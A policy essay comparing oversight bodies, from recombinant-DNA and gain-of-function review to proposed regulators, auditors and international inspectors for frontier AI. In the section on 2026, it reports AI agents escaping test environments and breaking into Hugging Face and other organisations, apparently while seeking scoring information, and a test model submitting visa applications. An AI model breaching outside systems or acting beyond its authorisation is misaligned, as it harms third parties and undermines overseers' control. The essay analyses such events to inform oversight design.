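Biologists faced the problem of reviewing their own field before the collider physicists did. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria with new genes could spread disease. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they had discussed the risks.

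About 140 people, most of them scientists, met for this purpose in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger, and that researchers should not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. The pause had held until the conference, probably because relatively few laboratories could do the work and the researchers had asked for the pause themselves.

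The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 based largely on the Asilomar agreement. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee helped write them and reviewed the riskiest experiments. Scientists dominated the committee at first, but in 1978 the government enlarged it and added more people from outside the field. It usually met in public.

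As years passed without a serious accident, NIH relaxed the rules and left most reviews to biosafety committees at each university or institute. It replaced the national committee in 2019 with one that has a broader advisory role. The guidelines still apply to institutions that accept NIH money, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

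### The funding pause of 2014

In 2012 two teams published studies in which they altered a deadly bird flu virus so it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Experiments that give an organism a new or stronger trait are called gain-of-function research. Most are harmless, but these two suggested how the virus might become able to cause a human pandemic. In June 2014 a federal laboratory accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and in July government researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room.

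That autumn the government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects. In 2016 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended that experts from several fields review such projects before the government funded them. The pause ended in 2017, when the health department set up such a review.

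### The 2017 review committee

The Department of Health and Human Services, of which NIH is a part, created a review group for research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are microbes that scientists have made more contagious or more harmful and that could probably spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes how a project reached the group:

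1. A researcher applied for money from an agency in the department, usually NIH.
2. The agency judged whether the work could be "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen.
3. If so, and if it was considering funding the work, the agency referred the proposal to the review group.
4. The group weighed the risks against the benefits, asked whether a safer method would work as well and checked whether the laboratory could do the work safely.
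5. It sent the agency a recommendation, which the agency could reject.

Between 2017 and September 2022, the group reviewed three proposals, all involving influenza and all from one NIH institute. Two were bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had stopped, and the group allowed them to continue. It was willing to approve the third with extra precautions, but the researchers changed their methods and no longer needed an enhanced pathogen.

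Three projects is a small number compared with the 21 affected by the pause, although the two counts are based on different definitions. Such work may be rare, or scientists may have avoided proposing it. Agencies may also have failed to refer some projects, and the group had no way to find out.

GAO compared the system with five elements of effective oversight that it had earlier used to assess nuclear safety.

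| Element | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Ability to perform reviews | The group could review only what funders sent, and "reasonably anticipated" had no agreed meaning |
| Transparency | The department did not publish who the members were or how they applied the criteria |
| Technical expertise | GAO could not assess it properly without more information about the members |
| Independence | Funders used internal committees, separate from the researchers, to decide what to refer |
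| Enforcement | The group could only advise, but NIH's conditions for the two bird flu projects matched its advice |

Scientists and policymakers criticised the secret membership because they could not tell whether the members had the right expertise. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, which is a serious reason to withhold names. But the department could have published the members' qualifications without identifying them, and NIH already publishes how it chooses the reviewers of ordinary grants.

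GAO recommended that the department define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about the reviewers and their methods. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It had not carried out either one by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

Four of the eight experts GAO interviewed for that audit said the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and the other four disagreed. Seven of the eight accepted that it could be dangerous. None of the published sources GAO examined identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such work, though some raised the possibility that COVID-19 had.

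### The 2025 order and the present policy

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. NIH suspended projects the following month. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, puts the number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some scientists questioned the tuberculosis suspensions because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

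The policy that followed (United States Government, 2026) is dated 20 July 2026 and replaces both the 2017 guidance and a 2024 version. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results. These include making a microbe more contagious, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. The policy also covers the creation of "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life.

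Research that might produce one of these results, but probably would not, can still receive money after review:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project might be dangerous.
2. The researcher's institution certifies the statement. If there may be a danger, a committee of at least five experts there helps assess the risks and benefits.
3. The funding agency checks the statements and looks for dangerous projects that researchers have missed.
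4. A single national review body studies the proposal, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
5. The funding agency decides. If it funds the project, the institution's committee checks the safety plan at least once a year.

The policy addresses some of GAO's criticisms. The national body must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared safe. A researcher who makes a false declaration can lose federal funding for up to five years.

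The definitions remain vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. In *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), RAND urges agencies to adopt objective criteria. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other experts worry the ban will leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson is more favourable. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he welcomes the case-by-case review because no list could cover everything biologists might try.

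The policy also excludes results that experts consider technically possible but "highly unlikely". Without a limit like this, reviewers would have to examine almost every experiment on a microbe. But a highly unlikely result may still deserve a review if it could cause a pandemic that kills millions, and the experts who call it unlikely may be wrong.

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the national body, but it is unclear whether they did. A 17 November summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the July policy but no later steps. The policy gives two deadlines for issuing detailed guidance, 120 days and 180 days, so the guidance was due on either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. The 2025 suspensions continue until both the guidance and the new review process are in place.

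### The problem of referral

An oversight body can review only the cases it knows about. Under the 2017 system, the funding agency, which might already want to support a project, decided whether the review group saw it. One NIH grant paid for research on bat coronaviruses by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance. NIH officials decided that the research fell outside the rules because nobody had shown that the viruses infected humans and they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people. They may have been right, but the review group did not get to check their decision.

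The Pentagon has the same problem when a military service judges whether its own weapon is exempt from senior review. The collider reviews also depended on referral. Brookhaven's director appointed a panel after a public controversy, and a less famous experiment might have started without a review.

Some triggers rely on a list instead of a judgment. The US government keeps a list of especially dangerous microbes, and any laboratory that holds one must register and accept inspections. A list is easy to check, but it can miss new dangers. In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told the government about plans to enhance the virus that causes COVID-19, which was not on the list. Seven months later, the government listed certain hybrids that combine that virus with the original SARS virus. If the official had said nothing, inspectors might not have learned of the plans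 in time.

The 2026 policy moves away from lists and has researchers judge the risk. This can cover microbes nobody has thought to list, but it gives the first decision to the person who most wants the experiment to go ahead. Random audits help, but even if the national body audits the full quarter of negative declarations each year, three out of four wrong ones will escape. A one-in-four chance of losing five years of funding should deter most deliberate lies, but it will do less to prevent honest mistakes. The policy also sets no minimum number of audits, so the body could carry out none.

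Audits would also show how often referral fails. If the body checked 300 randomly chosen declarations and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all declarations were wrong. That would be reassuring for ordinary research, but the body could still miss a few dangerous projects among thousands.

Some research falls outside the oversight system. Federal officials interviewed by GAO could not say how much work on enhanced pathogens is privately funded. The new policy requires institutions that receive federal life sciences funding to report dangerous work funded by others as well. It only encourages companies without such funding to follow the rules, and making the rules binding on them would require a new law. The policy also generally permits research done entirely on computers, including the design of new biological agents, until someone proposes to make one.

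A trigger for referring AI systems to review would work better if it depended on facts that an outsider can check. A utility may sincerely believe that its control-room software is safe, so a rule based only on the utility's opinion would produce few referrals. An inspector can much more easily find out whether the software can disconnect customers without an operator's approval. The oversight body would still need the power to call in systems that meet no listed condition, since the people who write the conditions cannot foresee every danger.

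## Oversight bodies proposed for the most capable AI systems

A factual trigger for review would suit a grid operator's software, but it is harder to set for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) because the developer may not know where customers will connect it. One customer might use the model to draft letters and another to recommend military targets. Several groups have therefore proposed bodies that would oversee the model, or the company behind it, before anyone decides how to use the model. These proposals gained support in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of outside organisations.

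### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that had been running with faulty settings since April.

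A regulator that checked models only before their public release would have missed these incidents, because they happened during the companies' own tests. The affected organisations had not agreed to take part in them. Outsiders learned of the problems late. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, and Anthropic's disclosure came months after its earliest tests.

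The incidents showed that a company may not know what its agents are doing. They are weaker evidence that a catastrophe is close, because METR concluded that the agents had mainly been looking for information about how the test would be scored, and neither company permanently lost control of a model. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that the incidents added to concern in Washington, where lawmakers already faced pressure from voters to slow AI down.

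### Three detailed designs

The most developed proposals differ mainly in what they would examine. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls for a national body to test frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors examine whole companies. *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published by Just Security during the Biden administration, calls for a board with access to secret government systems.

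| | Testing body (Nguyen and colleagues) | Company audits (Brundage and colleagues) | National-security board (Just Security) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | Long-term agreements with the companies | A regular schedule, new releases and serious incidents | Use of AI in any national security system |
| Who carries it out? | Public-interest institutions | Accredited private auditors | Full-time members and technical staff |
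| What evidence do they see? | Models, including unreleased ones | Models, training records and staff interviews | Classified documents, data, models and officials |
| What can they order? | Nothing specified | Nothing | Nothing, but they can recommend that an agency stop using a system |
| To whom do they answer? | Possibly a financial regulator | An "auditor of auditors" | Congress, through reports |

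None of the three designs includes a clear power to stop a deployment.

### Who writes the tests and who pays for them?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American brokers, is funded by them, and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under Hassabis' plan, companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The body would then in effect have a veto over American releases, though 30 days is short compared with the five years that certifying an airliner often takes.

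Nguyen and colleagues think the FINRA model could work, but they worry about the industry's money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities turned out to be bad investments. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members a majority on its board. But those members can acquire conflicts of interest too. The proposal therefore divides the work into three parts:

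- Safety specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies would pay for them.
- Infrastructure means the shared tools for testing. Companies would pay for these through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks.
- Evaluation is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of public service would do it. For example, RAND, which can handle secret research, might work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

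The division is sensible because a company that pays for the test equipment has little say over the pass mark. The separation is incomplete, though, since whoever builds the equipment influences what it can measure. The proposal also doesn't specify who would pay the evaluators or what would happen to a model that failed.

The proposal is stronger on access. Companies now decide whether to let outsiders test a model, usually for one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. The proposal would combine funding and access in multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Access would include models that a company uses only internally, such as those involved in the July attack.

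Some test results would be dangerous to publish. A report that a model can disable a certain type of power-station controller would help an enemy, and a body with access to every company's unreleased models would attract spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing general ratings, giving detailed findings to the company whose model was tested, and reserving the most sensitive details for officials with security clearances. They would let intelligence agencies tell the testers about threats but not write the tests. They want these rules in place before any finding is kept secret, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

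They also admit that nobody has a settled method for measuring what frontier models can do. The body would describe its early results as provisional and certify a company's processes and monitoring rather than a single version of a model. Provisional results may be good enough for releasing a chatbot but are a poor basis for letting the same model disconnect a city's electricity.

### Audits of whole companies

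Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a model is not enough, because a company's security, hardware or decisions can cause harm even if the company never releases the model. They published this argument six months before the Hugging Face attack. The auditors they propose would examine any developer whose models are no more than a year behind the best available. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

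Audits vary in how much they can prove, so the proposal defines four assurance levels.

| Level | What the auditors can offer | When it could be used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides | Now, as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader view of its risks | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
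| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

For now, auditors cannot rule out that a company has hidden something important from them, as Boeing did from the FAA. This matters most when a deployment cannot be reversed.

The usual weakness of audits is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at AI companies. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other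 companies. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models and would probably gain business from the plan, but the safeguards are reasonable regardless.

An auditor could not stop a company from releasing a model. The pressure would have to come from insurers and from customers, including governments, which could refuse to buy from a company without a suitable audit. An electricity regulator could similarly forbid utilities to connect a model to their controls unless its developer had a current audit. The regulator would then have to decide what happens when the audit lapses. Under the proposal, findings expire automatically once the facts behind them change, and a model can change within days. A utility that depended on the model might not be able to disconnect it safely that quickly.

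### A board that can read secrets

Private auditors would struggle to review military and intelligence systems because much of the evidence is secret. Just Security uses the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as its model, which has reviewed American counterterrorism programmes since the years after the September 2001 attacks. The board can read classified documents and question officials. It can only make recommendations, but its public reports have informed congressional debates about surveillance.

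The proposed board would review AI in all national security systems, including autonomous weapons, beginning with the decision to deploy them. Each agency would name a senior official to tell the board about existing and planned systems. This would help with referral, although the official would still work for the agency under review. The board could recommend that an agency stop using a system if the need for it did not clearly outweigh the risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

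That standard suits surveillance better than weapons. If the tank-hunting drone killed foreign farmers by mistake, the main problem would be their deaths, not a breach of privacy or American civil liberties. A board that reviewed weapons would need an explicit duty to consider physical harm, including to people abroad.

The existing board is also small. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist, and its budget that year was $12.3 million. The counterterrorism effort it oversees cost an estimated $175 billion in 2018. Only the chair works full-time. Most members have left after about three years of their six-year terms, and the board has often lacked a quorum. The proposal would make every member full-time, raise the pay of technical staff and add a committee of outside experts.

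#### What happened to the board in 2025

In January 2025 the White House removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum. Two of the three sued. A federal judge ruled in May that their removal was unlawful, but in July an appeals court suspended that ruling while it considered the case.

The law allows no more than three members from one party, but it does not expressly prevent the president from dismissing them. The board for nuclear weapons plants lost its quorum the same year because nobody filled its empty seats. A new board for military AI could fail in either way if the president controlled both appointments and dismissals.

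Just Security's *Government Use of AI is Expanding* considers GAO as an alternative. Because GAO works for Congress, it is better placed to challenge the president's agencies, but it may lack the authority to change what they do. The article prefers an independent commission that would review agencies' own risk assessments, either regularly or after complaints from the public. Complaints could be a useful way to trigger reviews of an AI system that decides on benefits, but they would be much less useful for a secret weapon, because the public may not know it exists.

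#### The Senate's alternative

Other proposals would leave approval with the Pentagon. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would require a senior official's written approval for each "high-consequence" use of AI. It would cover software that recommends targets and some cyber operations, neither of which requires senior review under the current directive. It would also ban most autonomous weapons other than defensive ones, so it would probably allow a ship's defensive gun but not a tank-hunting drone.

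The Pentagon would normally have to tell Congress 15 days before the first deployment in a new category, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Congress would then have time to ask questions, but it could block the system only by passing a law. The bill would also require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report theft or tampering within 72 hours, and unauthorised action by a model within seven days.

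### What the law can already stop

The European Commission has stronger powers than any of these bodies would have. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer, with the same limits as for high-risk systems.

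The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument than asking developers whether their models are dangerous. But better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer calculations, so the Commission may also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

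Even with these powers, the Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so a company can release one in the EU without waiting for the Commission to test it. If the Commission later orders a withdrawal, the company may still be able to use the model elsewhere.

American states have concentrated on outside assessors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could use its certificate as a defence if sued over an injury. This would reward companies for accepting outside review, but certifiers competing for their business would have a conflict of interest like that of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's checks. A certifier could withdraw its certificate but not take the model off the market. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency, which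 would also receive reports of misconduct.

SB 315 in Illinois includes an audit requirement. A requirement is more useful than a reward such as a certificate, because the most reckless company may be the least interested in earning one. Someone must still act on a bad audit result.

### The White House accord and the new task force

The Trump administration has relied mostly on promises. In June 2026 it ordered a voluntary system for government agencies to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

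Embedded evaluators could watch training and internal tests, where the 2026 incidents began. They would resemble the inspectors who work at each American nuclear plant, except that those inspectors work for the regulator and the plant's owner cannot remove them. An AI company can end a voluntary arrangement just when the evaluators become inconvenient.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of checks:

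1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audit reports and enforces repairs.

Only the board committee can issue orders, and its members are directors of the company. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken promise as a deceptive business practice. It is already investigating several AI companies.

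In an opinion article, *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai criticised the accord and asked who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair because each AI company will hire its own auditor.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. All four answer to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the task force will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure companies, among others.

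The task force is supposed to both keep the United States ahead in AI and protect the public. These goals conflict, much as the old Atomic Energy Commission's did. Michael's position is a clear example. He will build the system through which AI companies report incidents to the government, but his Pentagon job is to develop military technology, and he is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development begins.

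The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should deal with AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs. They also commissioned a study of AI's risks from the president's science advisers, covering critical infrastructure among other subjects. They discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

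Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton could let companies create an organisation to set safety and security standards, a more formal kind of self-regulation. Clayton would know the FINRA model of self-regulation well, since he chaired the SEC during Trump's first term. In October, Nguyen wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective, but only if the government and others take part.

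#### What has happened since October

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates. Each company should form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors could therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards the auditors are supposed to check. This would help if the auditors could improve weak standards, but the companies will still have the final say.

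The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force will coordinate investigations and court cases under existing law and advise on new rules. The threat of prosecution may make companies more careful, but prosecutors usually act after the harm and have no duty to review a model beforehand. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities in Congress will investigate the AI companies. Congressional committees can compel testimony, which may reveal facts that a company's own auditor would keep confidential.

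### Could an international agency inspect AI?

A national body may hesitate to delay a model if it fears that foreign competitors will move ahead. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of which discuss this idea.

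A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and IAEA inspectors measure samples, seal containers and review camera footage to check whether any is missing. They pay particular attention to amounts large enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

#### What inspectors would count

The best candidate for an AI oversight agency to track is the advanced computer chips used to train models. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The agency could start with the manufacturers' sales records and then check how many chips each data centre holds.

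A leading chip of 2023 could perform roughly 400 trillion useful calculations a second during training. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in about 29 days, while one with 100 chips would need almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore ignore most small computer rooms and concentrate on a limited number of very large sites.

Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, argues that this could make checking an AI treaty about as manageable as past nuclear inspections, but only if the technical methods and institutions are developed in advance. Counting chips would not be enough, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. Inspectors would need some way to tell what a company had used its chips for without seeing all its secrets.

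#### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Chips are harder to find than plutonium because they give off no radiation. A trained model is even harder to control because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Inspectors could account for every chip in a country without knowing that someone had sent a trained model abroad. Training methods also improve, so a number of chips too small to train a dangerous model when countries signed a treaty might later be enough.

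Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years. Countries also disagree about how dangerous AI is. The bombing of Hiroshima had left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree on international control. The Soviet government rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, because it seemed likely to preserve the American lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than 20 years later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

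The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checks that other countries do not build any. An AI agency would instead have to inspect the countries leading in AI, above all the United States and China. If the IAEA finds a violation, it can report the country to the United Nations Security Council but cannot close a plant. An AI agency with the same powers would be even weaker, because the United States and China could each veto any Security Council action against themselves.

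The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has failed to detect nuclear activities that countries did not declare. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were checking its declared material, and the inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained wider rights to visit undeclared sites in countries that agree to such visits.

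Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite these differences, because a policy that worked for uranium can teach something even if it would fail for software. Many of the researchers she cites prefer combining features of several organisations to copying the IAEA. A modest agency could set common testing methods and share incident reports while governments work out whether they can agree on inspections.

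Even a successful agency of this kind would monitor training more closely than use, because a data centre with 10,000 chips is hard to hide, but a finished model can run on far fewer. The tank-hunting drone might carry only one chip. Someone closer to the grid or the weapon would still have to decide whether to switch the model on.

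## Who should sit on the body and to whom it should answer

An oversight body's decisions depend partly on who appoints its members, who pays them and who can dismiss them. The table compares 11 existing bodies on these points. "For cause" means the law lets the president dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office.

| Body | Members | Appointed by, and term | Who can dismiss them | Money | Secret evidence | Power over a system | Publication |
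|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's senior reviewers | 3 at each stage | President and Senate, mostly no fixed term | President | Pentagon budget | Yes | Each can refuse a weapon | None required |
| FERC | 5 | President and Senate, 5 years | President, for cause (now doubtful) | Charges on energy companies | Some | Approves grid standards, fines companies | Orders |
| NRC | 5 | President and Senate, 5 years | President, for cause (now doubtful) | Mostly fees from licence holders | Yes | Can refuse a reactor | Decisions |
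| Reactor advisory committee | Up to 15 | NRC, 4 years | NRC | NRC budget | Yes | Advice | Letters |
| FAA | 1 head | President and Senate, 5 years | President | Aviation taxes and general revenue | Some | Can refuse a design or ground a fleet | Rules and orders |
| NTSB | 5 | President and Senate, 5 years | President, for cause (now doubtful) | Appropriation | Seldom needed | Advice | Reports |
| Nuclear weapons plant board (DNFSB) | 5 | President and Senate, 5 years | President (limits untested) | Appropriation | Yes | Advice, with a duty to respond | Unclassified advice |
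| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | 5 | President and Senate, 6 years | President, under an interim ruling | Appropriation | Yes | Advice | Unclassified reports |
| GAO | 1 head | President and Senate, 15 years | Congress | Appropriation | Yes, with limits | Advice | Most reports |
| Britain's Military Aviation Authority | 1 head | Ministry of Defence | Ministry of Defence | Ministry budget | Yes | Can refuse a certificate | Rules, few findings |
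| European Commission, for AI models | 27 | EU governments and Parliament, 5 years | Parliament, all together | EU budget | Companies' secrets | Can withdraw a model | Main decisions |

Few of the bodies have both power and independence. The president can dismiss the members of most American bodies that can reject a system, or probably can since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026. GAO's head is the hardest to dismiss, but GAO can only advise. The two military bodies that approve systems see some of the most sensitive evidence and publish the least. None of the 11 bodies reserves a seat for the people a failure would harm.

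### Experts and people at risk

A body reviewing the control-room AI needs engineers who can judge whether the tests were any good. But a panel of only AI engineers might check the software carefully and miss problems outside it. Boeing's worst assumption about MCAS was about how fast pilots would react, which a psychologist or an airline pilot was better placed to question than a programmer.

Specialists from different fields will not necessarily share what they know when they meet. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups of students to choose between three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, more than 80% of groups picked the best candidate. When the experimenters divided that candidate's good points among the members, fewer than a quarter of groups made the same choice, because they mostly discussed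 what everyone already knew. A chair can reduce this problem by collecting each member's written findings before the meeting.

People who would bear the harm can seldom check a system's failure rate, but they may know which failures matter most. An engineer may see a district as 40 megawatts of demand, while an emergency planner at a hospital there knows how long the generators will last. The people most at risk from the tank-hunting drone live abroad and cannot sit on a Pentagon panel. Someone who has investigated civilian casualties could represent their interests, though imperfectly.

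The usual objection is that lay members become decoration. They lose every technical argument, and the government then points to their presence as proof that it consulted the public. Two such members with a technical adviser of their own would be harder to brush aside than one without help. A nine-member body might look like this:

| Seats | Grid system | Tank-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Engineers who test AI models for faults | Engineers who test AI models for faults |
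| 2 | Power-system engineers | Engineers who know sensors and jamming |
| 1 | Former control-room operator | Former field commander |
| 1 | Specialist in human error | Specialist in human error |
| 1 | Energy lawyer | Specialist in the law of war |
| 2 | Hospital emergency planner and consumer advocate | Investigator of civilian casualties and humanitarian doctor |

No research shows that nine is the right number. It covers the main subjects and is small enough for a real discussion.

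### Should AI companies have seats?

An academic's knowledge of AI may be a year out of date, so there is a case for giving developers seats. Research on drug approval suggests how their financial ties might affect their votes. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) covers 15 years of votes by experts who advise the US drug regulator. Experts with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it. Those who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. Companies may have hired people who already liked their drugs, so the money did not necessarily change anyone's mind. Either way, a member tied to one applicant is a worse choice than someone who has worked for several companies.

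Making members declare their interests is not enough. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about the payment, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration.

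Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher on companies, perhaps to show off their skill. The patent examiners are probably the closer comparison for reviewers of AI models, who can't impress future employers by winning hard cases.

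Sensible rules would be:

- nobody who works for an AI developer or an operator, or owns its shares, may vote;
- former employees stay out of decisions about their old employer and its direct rivals for three years;
- members may not work for an applicant for two years after they leave, and receive some pay during that time;
- companies answer the body's questions and leave before it discusses the case.

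The ban on rivals matters because a competitor could vote against a safe system to delay it. The rules would put off some good candidates, since AI companies pay far more than governments. Paying former members for two years would be expensive, but an approval influenced by a future employer would do more harm.

### Cleared outsiders for military work

The Drell panel of cleared outsiders was temporary, but the court that approves American intelligence surveillance has had a permanent list of such outsiders, mostly lawyers, since 2015. The judges can ask them to argue about important new questions, on which the court would otherwise usually hear only the government's side. An oversight body for weapons could similarly have a cleared expert argue against each approval.

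The government grants security clearances and can withdraw them, and courts rarely interfere. President Trump revoked several former officials' clearances in 2025. People who already hold clearances have usually worked for the armed forces, the weapons laboratories or their contractors, so they may share the assumptions the body is supposed to test. A body could widen its pool of candidates by choosing experts first and clearing them afterwards, though clearing them can take many months.

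The government can also stop funding a body. JASON, a group of academic scientists that has studied secret military problems since 1960, chooses its own members, which protects it from political appointments. In 2019 the Pentagon let the group's main contract lapse. JASON survived because the agency that builds nuclear weapons took over the contract.

### Fees or public money?

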